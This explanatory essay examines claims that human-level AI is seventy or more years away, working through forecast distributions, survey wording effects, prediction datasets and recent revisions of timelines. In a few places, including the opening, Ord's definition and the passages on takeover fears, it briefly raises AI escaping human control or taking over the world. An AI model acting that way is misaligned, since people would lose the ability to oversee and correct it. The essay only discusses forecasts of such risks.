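# Claims that human-level AI is seventy or more years away, and what they are worth as evidence

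## What is being claimed when someone says AI is seventy or more years away?

Human-level artificial intelligence, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would be able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. It would more likely be many copies of a program than a single machine. Researchers, companies and forecasters have long tried to estimate when it will exist, and their answers range from the next year or two to never. They care about the date because they expect AGI to cause upheaval in employment, science and military power, and some researchers also see a risk that people will lose control of the systems they have built.

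People often respond to forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon by saying that it is seventy or more years away, so nobody needs to think about it yet. Seventy is a round number with no single known origin. For a long time, the people with early dates were the ones expected to argue their case. Helen Toner, in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), recalls that human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim, and points to a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036. The debate has since moved, and the philosopher Toby Ord compares its two ends in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, Ord's good example of someone with *long* timelines,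 has 2045 as his middle estimate for the automation of all remote work. Seventy years from now is 2096, about half a century after Erdil's date.

### A timeline is a spread of probability

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will exist. People usually give a single year, but most careful forecasters assign a probability to each year, and perhaps some probability to "never". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, publishes his whole distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single year he considers most likely is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, the year by which he puts the chance at 50%. He also gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

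A "two-year timeline" could refer to the mode, mean or median of someone's forecast for when AGI will arrive. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note from 2026, compares the three. The mode, or most likely single year, tends to be the earliest, because these distributions rise quickly and then trail off over decades. The mean is useless for anyone who allows some chance of "never", because including an infinite wait makes the average infinite. Most surveys and forecasting sites report the median, but a person who thinks "never" is more likely than not has no median date.

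Surveys have to build such a distribution from a few answers. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which they would give the event a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. It asked the other half for the chance they would give it within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person thus gave three points. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and averaged the curves.

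The width of these distributions is easy to underestimate. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, so although his median is twelve years away, he also gives a one in ten chance that such AI takes more than a century. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, he would not rule out nine months. Two people who seem to disagree, one insisting that it could arrive next year and the other that it could take a hundred years, may hold the same view and be describing opposite ends of its range.

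### What has to arrive

A forecast also has to specify the event it is dating. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, complained in 2016 that forecasts of human-level AI rarely define the capability they mean, so two forecasts may concern radically different things. Definitions still vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, collects eight. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work", while other definitions require parity with the best human experts, or economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already count as AGI. Someone who agrees with that article and someone who says "seventy years" are probably talking about different things.

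Two terms come up constantly, both defined in the AI Impacts surveys reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, with no human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is a qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Both also carry the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a world in which machines could do every job would satisfy either definition, even if employers had not yet handed over any jobs. The two terms seem to describe nearly the same event, but respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI.

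Other writers use these terms differently. In an earlier survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, Müller and Bostrom used HLMI to mean machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than every task. Sarma and colleagues say the FAOL forecast requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question's wording excludes this requirement, though Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may also have assumed it.

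Because HLMI and FAOL cover every task or occupation, a date for either is a date for the last one that machines become able to do. Open Philanthropy observed that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. A forecaster could therefore put FAOL seventy years away and still expect most of the upheaval well before then.

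The existence of a capability is also different from its use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, so the gap may be much shorter for AI. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

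### Four claims that sound alike

Even if the speaker has settled on a definition of AI, the claim that it is seventy years off could mean at least four things.

The claim could be a median date, meaning that the speaker thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by 2096 as to arrive later or never.

The claim could instead mean that human-level AI almost certainly won't come sooner. In conversation, most listeners probably take it this way. Ord remarks that academics may hope the public will understand a named year as a median, while most people treat it as the point after which they can complain that the thing hasn't happened. They would therefore hear "even odds by 2096" as "not until 2096".

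The period that "not in our lifetimes" covers depends on who is talking. For a twenty-year-old who expects to reach ninety, it is seventy years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), defines "not in my lifetime" as not before 2050, when he will just have turned 95. He applies the phrase to a robot that really understands what it is and what people are, at about the level of a six-year-old. His prediction covered 32 years when he made it and now covers a little over 23, and he makes no prediction about the years after that.

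Another claim, "never by present methods", contains no date. Tom Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, reported for the news agency AFP that many researchers regard company leaders' talk of imminent human-level AI as marketing spin. A researcher can believe that today's techniques will not lead to AGI without having a view on when better ones will arrive. Concluding that AGI is seventy years away also requires the premise that the missing ideas are many decades away, which sceptics about current methods need not accept. Brooks predicted in 2018 that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the dominant technique of the time, would emerge between 2023 and 2027.

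### How far apart the claims are in numbers

The gap between a median of seventy years and near-certainty of nothing for seventy years is much wider than it sounds, and a simple model shows how wide. Let the hazard rate, *h*, be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, and suppose for now that *h* is the same every year. The chance of getting through *t* years without AGI is then (1 − *h*)^*t*, and the chance that it arrives within *t* years is

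1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*.

If human-level AI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year until it arrives, a median of 70 years means that (1 − *h*)^70 = 0.5, so *h* is about 1%. The chance of arrival is then about 9% within 10 years, 18% within 20 and 26% within 30. For someone who is 95% sure it won't arrive within 70 years, (1 − *h*)^70 = 0.95, so *h* is about 0.07% and the chance of arrival within 10 years is about 0.7%, roughly a thirteenth of the chance under the median claim.

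The same calculation applies to floods. *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, from the US Geological Survey, explains that a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, and that a house on such a floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. A table for residents of Gwinnett County, Georgia, puts the chance at 39% over 50 years. The average gap between such floods is 100 years, but the median wait, by the formula above, is 69. A person who gives AGI a median of seventy years, at a constant rate, is therefore giving it about a 1% chance of arriving in any given year, the same as a 100-year flood.

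The constant rate is a simplification. Someone who believes that basic ideas are still missing would put the rate near zero today and higher later, once people have found those ideas. If the rate starts at zero and rises linearly, with the median still at 70 years, it reaches about 2% a year by year 70. The chance of human-level AI within the first decade is then 1.4%, compared with 9% under a constant rate.

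| Claim | Yearly rate | Within 10 years | Within 20 | Within 30 | Within 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 70 years, constant rate | 1% | 9% | 18% | 26% | 50% |
| Median of 70 years, rate rising from zero | 0% to 2% | 1.4% | 5.5% | 12% | 50% |
| 95% sure of nothing in 70 years, constant rate | 0.07% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 95% sure of nothing in 70 years, rate rising from zero | 0% to 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5% |

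If the rate rises steeply enough, someone with a long median can consistently hold that human-level AI has almost no chance of arriving in the next ten years. But they then need a reason to think the rate is close to zero now, which the median alone does not provide. Even with the rising rate, the chance of arrival within thirty years is 12%.

The yearly chance of human-level AI arriving can also fall over time. Kokotajlo's median is four years away. If the yearly chance stayed constant, that would leave only about a 1% chance of a wait longer than 25 years. He gives 10%, which amounts to thinking the wait could be long if the current burst of progress falls short.

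Actual forecasts with very late medians can look much like the constant rate. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, 93 years on, and a 10% chance by 2037. A constant rate with a 93-year median also gives 10% by 2037. The agreement is partly an effect of averaging, since a few respondents with very early dates are enough to put some probability in the near years, so it doesn't show that any one respondent believes in a constant rate. Still, the group forecast included a one-in-ten chance of FAOL within fourteen years, so nobody can cite it as near-certainty that FAOL won't come soon.

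If AGI has a constant rate of arrival and ten years pass without it, the median is still seventy years away. A forecaster who says "seventy years" in 2026 and again in 2036 may therefore be consistent, but not if he meant a particular date.

### Where a yearly rate could come from

The 1% figure for floods comes from counting past floods. A base rate is how often something happens in a set of comparable past cases, and hydrologists get theirs from the highest flow a river gauge records each year. USGS has 98 years of data for the Embarras River at Ste. Marie, Illinois. Floods above a certain size have come 4 to 28 years apart, with an average gap of about 10 years, so the base rate for a flood of that size is about one in ten per year.

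The reference class is the set of cases chosen for comparison, and choosing it is often the harder part. For example, a homeowner whose town has spent the last twenty years paving the fields upstream could count floods over the whole century or only those since the paving, when rain began to run off faster. The full record gives her more data, but the recent floods better reflect the river as it is now. USGS warns that the size of a 100-year flood may change over time for this kind of reason.

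AGI has never arrived, so any base rate for its arrival has to come from cases that only resemble it. One possible reference class is past predictions about AI, and another is the invention of other difficult technologies. These classes may give different answers, and much of the disagreement over long timelines is about which one to use.

### The date and the conclusion

The claim that AI is seventy or more years away becomes a dismissal only when someone offers it as a reason not to take the matter up now. A dismissal has two steps, and Toner's summary of the old debate shows both. One side said that an enormously consequential technology might be only a couple of decades off and that people had better prepare. The other side answered, "No it won't, so that would be a waste of time". "No it won't" is a forecast. The rest is a judgement about what to do, and it needs its own premises about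 how long preparation takes and how much is at stake. Toner thinks both positions were perfectly sensible at the time.

People who make this claim often defend the date, reasonably, as a median, but then conclude that nobody needs to bother with the subject, which requires near-certainty that human-level AI is far off. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives by 2096, and the chance of it arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, is constant, then there is about a one in eleven chance that it arrives by 2036. Someone who wants to dismiss the subject has to explain either why one in eleven is small enough to ignore or why the yearly chance is so much lower now than it will be later.

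Many people think human-level AI is far off without concluding that it can wait. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, three forecasters gave their median estimates of how long it would take to automate 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Erdil had by then spent at least hundreds of hours on the question, which suggests he didn't think it could wait. The researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as a group, put FAOL in the next century. Yet when 1,329 of them were asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 70% wanted it to have a higher priority than it did.

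## Who has said this, how often, and who has withdrawn it?

Most people who make public predictions about human-level AI give dates much closer than seventy years. In the best-known collection of such predictions, a little over a fifth put it more than 75 years away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes the 257 predictions they found, which go back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with human-comparable abilities. Armstrong and Sotala put claims that AI is impossible in a separate category, so the 95 do not include them.

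AI Impacts later cut the 95 predictions to 65, as it explains in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, repeat predictions made by one person within ten years, statements that weren't about general AI, and entries that seemed to come from a biased search. It also removed the results of several large surveys, each of which the original list counted as a single prediction, and added a few statements that the list had missed.

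### Turning statements into dates

Few of these people said anything as exact as "a 50% chance by 2060". Stuart Armstrong was the first to convert their remarks into years, giving every statement a "median" date. Where the speaker gave a range, he took the midpoint. Where the speaker predicted something weaker or stronger than human-level AI and gave no other date, he used that date unchanged. He had to make judgement calls on phrases like "during this century", which could be a range or a deadline. Such choices could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart under his rules, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

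AI Impacts recorded up to two dates per statement: the earliest year by which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which the speaker implied that it was less likely than not. The statement "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date, 2080, because AI could still come in 2081 or never. The medians were 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second. The mean was 2067 for both, but a few extreme outliers account for much of that.

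Armstrong then used the first kind of date to count how many people expected a very long wait. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports his figures, and the last column below shows the group sizes that would reproduce his percentages.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Probable number of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
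| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

These groups are so small that the 8% of AGI researchers is probably one person, and the 50% of "others" is probably four people out of eight. Even if the 22 AI researchers were a random sample of their field, five out of 22 would be compatible with a true share between about 10% and 43%.

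The counting method can also make the total too low or too high. A speaker who said only that AI would not exist by 2100 gave no date by which it would exist, and so is left out of the table, although dismissals are often phrased this way. AI Impacts would record "AI will obviously exist before 3000 AD" as a prediction for the year 3000, even if the speaker expected AI in 2040. "About a fifth" is therefore a fair estimate for people who named a date in public, but it has a wide margin of error.

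### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala drew the stronger conclusion that, among the original 95 predictions, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. If that were right, a professor's "seventy years" would be no better evidence than a journalist's. Grace, who founded AI Impacts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert.

The dataset did have a column showing how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. This seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving further reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. Sixty-two predictions had that label and 33 did not, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala reported comparing. Both men agreed that they had probably misread the column.

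Their "experts" were therefore a mixture of experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who deferred to experts. Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, was classed as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach was classed as an expert. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but another thirty were doubtful for other reasons, and she concluded that the finding was weak evidence about experts.

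Her correction removes the evidence that experts and other people predict alike, but it doesn't show that experts predict better. AI Impacts did find differences when it sorted people by what they worked on. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the six people who fitted no other category. Some of the gap between the first two groups probably comes from who chooses to work on AGI, since a person who thinks it is a century away has less reason to make a career of it.

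In the MIRI data, people's ages were almost entirely unrelated to how long they expected to wait for AI, with a correlation of −0.017. This counts against a popular explanation of the dates, the Maes-Garreau law, which is that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. If that were so, older people would predict shorter waits.

### People who volunteer a date and people who are asked

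Most of the predictions in the MIRI collection come from people who chose to speak publicly, which people are more likely to do when they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared these predictions with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave roughly the same dates, for an overall difference on the order of a decade. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that distant dates are more common among researchers than public statements imply.

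The same pattern is clearer in the field's early history. Only six predictions in the cleaned dataset date from before 1980, and all six expected a shorter wait than the dataset's median of 30 years. In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a survey of about ten times as many computer scientists as had made those early public predictions. Most respondents seem to have thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The original MIRI list counted the whole survey as one prediction, so a handful of enthusiasts outweighed dozens of more cautious colleagues. The impression that AI researchers of that period were uniformly overexcited probably comes from those enthusiasts.

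For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked 23 well-known people in AI for the year by which they thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI, and 18 answered. Their average was 2099, and ten of the 18 dates were seventy or more years away. Only Kurzweil, who said 2029, and Brooks, who said 2200, let Ford attach their names to their dates. Ford's group was small and he picked it himself, so it can't establish what the whole field thought. But in 2018 it was evidently normal for a leading AI researcher to believe AGI was seventy years off, though most who believed this didn't announce it.

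### Dismissals in the 2010s

The best-known dismissals of the period are much vaguer about dates than Ford's interviewees were. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison, which people have repeated ever since, implies that the problem is too distant to work on but gives no year, so nobody can check whether he was right about the timing.

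In January 2018, Brooks said that a robot with a six-year-old's understanding would not exist "in my lifetime", by which he meant only that it would not exist before 2050. That is compatible with the date of 2200 he gave in Ford's book, but only the later date is a claim of seventy years or more.

In a 2019 article for the technology site Mind Matters, Brendan Dixon found it "surprising that otherwise intelligent people fall for" worries about general AI. He said that researchers had made little or no progress towards it, and asked how AI could overtake humans by 2050 if self-driving cars were still at least a decade away. That is a reason to doubt a date 31 years ahead, but it doesn't support an estimate of seventy years or more.

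### Who has moved their dates

In 2007 Armstrong predicted AI in 2207, and he later found his own prediction in the MIRI data he was analysing. He included it as a non-expert's prediction and added that he no longer stood by it, but didn't say why.

The most famous change of mind is that of Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI. He left Google in May 2023 and said he had previously thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. That allowed for seventy years, though his usual estimate was much shorter. He now put it at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence, because he had come to think digital systems might learn in a better way than brains do. Many copies of the same model can each learn something different and then share it immediately.

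Forecasters as a group were also moving toward earlier dates. According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against building superintelligence, the community estimate on the prediction site Metaculus for the first truly general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The campaign has an obvious motive to pick this series, but the figures are specific enough to check. In 2023, Ege Erdil gave about 2063 as his date for automating remote work, and he now gives 2045.

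A further round of revisions came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company was improving its AI roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because the AI was helping with the research. In the following weeks, Croxton (2026) reported for the news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. The article's headline, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, made it seem as if many experts had recanted.

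The quoted words probably come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that Greenblatt described himself as seriously wrong and called METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still.) But Greenblatt had underestimated one year's acceleration. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. An earlier post on Redwood's blog, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, gives a median of about four years for an AI that could take over coding. Moving from a few years to one or two is an important change of mind, but Greenblatt was never an example of the view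 that AI is seventy years away.

Others also revised their dates that month. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, whose median in 2023 was 13 years, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who worry about an AI takeover generally used to place their worst fears perhaps a decade ahead, and now place them in the next few years.

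Some forecasters have also moved their dates later. The AI Futures Project did so at the end of 2025, when Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his own estimate was around 2030. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives 2034 as the group's revised date for superintelligence. Less than a year later, the group moved its dates earlier again. Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence comes in, but dates that move three years later and then three years earlier within twelve months are evidently not very firm.

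### How good the latest reason is

METR's finding was a best guess. It thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, saying that it could help competitors. Toby Ord objected that one of the models in the data, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, he said, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, replied that the public test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but it is hard for an outsider to assess.

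Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data later that month and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in its own rate of progress. The difference could mean that Anthropic has pulled ahead, that it was catching up, or that one of the measurements is misleading. Both companies' results concern tasks that are easy to score, and neither shows how soon AI will do messier work. The results justify changing a forecast somewhat, although Zvi thought that people who made large changes in November were mainly making up for not having done so months earlier.

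None of this bears directly on whether seventy years was ever a reasonable estimate. Someone with that median would have to shorten it drastically if they fully accepted METR's conclusion. Accepting only Ord's figure of 1.4 would give them less reason to shorten it, especially if they think current methods lack something essential that faster research of the same kind won't supply.

### Who still gives seventy years

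In 2025 and 2026, the prominent sceptics have argued mostly about the next few years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, celebrated the first retreat from *AI 2027* in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He claimed there that AGI probably won't come this decade. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. He is arguing against the idea that superintelligence is imminent, and his points about the charts are compatible with expecting AGI in fifteen years.

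At least one critic of short timelines has conceded. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post attacking people who expected AGI before 2030, now has a note at the top that reads "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" The note appears next to a remark about the post's combative tone and doesn't give a new date.

Brooks's 2026 review doesn't show whether he still stands by his date of 2200, because the prediction in it only runs to 2050. The 2023 AI Impacts survey comes closest to a current forecast of seventy or more years from a large group, with a median date of 2116 for full automation of labour.

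Some people probably still believe that human-level AI is seventy or more years away. Researchers who consider AGI remote have little reason to publish a date for it, but Ford found many of them by asking. The people who argue about timelines in public, however, now treat ten or twenty years as a long forecast. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He keeps the remaining 25% for later dates, partly because some smart people think they are possible and partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

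## What do surveys of AI researchers say, and why does the wording shift the date by decades?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and each time the date has depended heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey, researchers as a group put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, by 2047, then 24 years away. They didn't reach 50% for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, until 2116, then 93 years away. People can therefore cite the same survey to claim that researchers expect human-level AI in about 25 years or in about 90.

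| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace's *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 dates as waits of 45 and 120 years. AI Impacts invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. It drew on two of these venues in 2022 and six in 2023, which explains much of the jump in the number of respondents. About 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues point out that this is within the usual range for a large survey of experts, but the people who did not answer may think differently.

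The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the table come from an account of the survey by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. The FAOL date of 2098 is 72 years from 2026, so the latest survey in the series still gives a date seventy or more years away, but for only one of its two questions.

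Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly changed, while the FAOL date moved about 28 years later. Over the next fourteen months, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Each of these changes cut the expected wait by a little over a third. In the same period, the expected dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

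### The gap runs the wrong way

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should come no earlier than full automation of labor (FAOL). If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the chance of HLMI by any given year can't be higher than the chance of FAOL. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Grace originally intended "task" to be broad enough to include whole occupations. Respondents still put HLMI first, by 69 years in 2023.

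AI Impacts asked each researcher only one of the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. It assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. The people who ignored the survey might have moved both dates if they had answered, but their absence can't explain why the dates are so far apart.

The gap is there in what people typed, before any statistics. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from 2023. The first three rows below give the median answers from people who were asked for years, and the other rows give those from people who were asked for probabilities:

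| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The median answer for an even chance of FAOL was seventy years. Respondents who gave probabilities instead of years were more sceptical. At least half of them gave FAOL no chance of happening within ten years, and their median probability for fifty years was 10%. The typical respondent was close to certain that FAOL wouldn't happen soon, although the group's average left a real chance that it would.

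### What could explain it

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio the cause is still unclear in the 2024 results. They suggest several possible causes, some of which fit the data better than others.

One difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People answering the FAOL question may have allowed for a world war or some other collapse. This probably explains little of the gap. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the average forecast for FAOL didn't reach 20% until 2051, whereas the forecast for HLMI was already at 50% in 2047. If disruption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to believe that it would prevent more than three-fifths of the cases in which machines would otherwise have reached HLMI by 2047, and it is unlikely that many did.

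Respondents may also have pictured occupations as involving physical work and tasks as things done at a desk. Slow progress in robotics would then delay their forecasts for FAOL but not for HLMI. The survey has some evidence on this, because it asked people in the FAOL group to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sport and media with 39. If respondents had mainly been thinking about the limits of robotics, one would expect plumbers and electricians near the top. Many of these AI researchers apparently thought that work much like their own would be among the last to be automated.

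Some respondents may also have given dates for when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. An adoption delay as long as electricity's in American factories could explain part of the 69-year gap. Adoption could explain more of it if some respondents thought society would never accept a machine as a judge or a priest. The published answers don't show how many people read the question this way.

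The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. People in the FAOL group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to think of one of the last occupations that could be automated. They had to say when machines could do every occupation right after naming one that seemed especially hard to automate. Nobody asked the HLMI group to think of an especially hard task.

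The answers about retail salespeople fit this explanation. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance that machines could do the work of retail salespeople by 2073 was 90%, while the median chance for all occupations was 10%. They expected AI to take over an ordinary job fairly soon, and their doubts were about the last few occupations.

The HLMI group, by contrast, may have read "every task" as something like "most of what people do". Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave dates for 39 separate tasks. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, which is three years longer than they expected HLMI to take. Both answers could be right, since very few human workers can solve such problems, but they suggest that the people who gave dates for HLMI weren't checking them against the hardest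 tasks they could think of.

A more radical explanation is that most respondents had no forecast to report and made one up when asked, guided by the wording and perhaps by what their colleagues would find reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has used the gap to question what such answers are worth. There is good evidence that the wording influenced respondents. Those asked to give years for fixed probabilities of HLMI had a combined median of 17 years, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years had a median of 34. Both groups were forecasting the same event under the same definition, so the form of the answer alone doubled the median.

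Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues that found an even larger effect among college graduates. The graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

The evidence for social pressure is weaker. Both groups came from the same field and had similar colleagues, so a general wish to sound respectable should have affected both dates. Pressure to conform would also tend to bring answers together, but the middle 70% of answers for an even chance of FAOL ranged from 20 to 200 years. Respondents also don't seem to have a clear idea of what their colleagues think. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

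These explanations are compatible. A researcher who has never worked out a forecast is more likely to be swayed by having just thought about surgeons. But guesswork alone wouldn't produce a gap in the same direction in all four surveys, so something in the FAOL questions must be pushing the dates later. To find out what it is, AI Impacts could ask a random third of the FAOL group about full automation without the earlier questions, tell another third to assume no disruption, and give the rest the original questions. If the first third gave dates close to the HLMI ones, the order of the questions would be the main cause.

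It would still be unclear which date to believe. Thinking about particular jobs might lead people to correct a careless answer, or to dwell on the work they find hardest to imagine a machine doing. Even a careful answer may be inaccurate, and Grace and colleagues themselves note that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves, and both steps involve choices that could change the dates. For the first step it uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so the software looks for the one that makes

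(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

as small as possible, where each *p* is a probability that the respondent gave and each *q* is the curve's value at the same point. The date that people quote is the year in which the average height of all the curves reaches 50%.

Adamczewski objected to the first step. Squared differences count a change from 90% to almost 100% as a small error, although it removes nearly all of the respondent's doubt. In one of his examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds several hundredfold. More than 15% of the curves fitted extremely badly. He tried a measure of error that penalises such mistakes more heavily, then a more flexible family of curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the group forecast much, probably because most of the original curves were acceptable.

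The second step matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of FAOL by 2040 at 0%, 0%, 1%, 4% and 60%. The mean is 13%, almost entirely because of one person, while the median is 1%. Similarly, in the real answers, the median gives lower probabilities for the early years and higher ones for the later years than the mean that AI Impacts uses, so the median makes the combined forecast look more confident.

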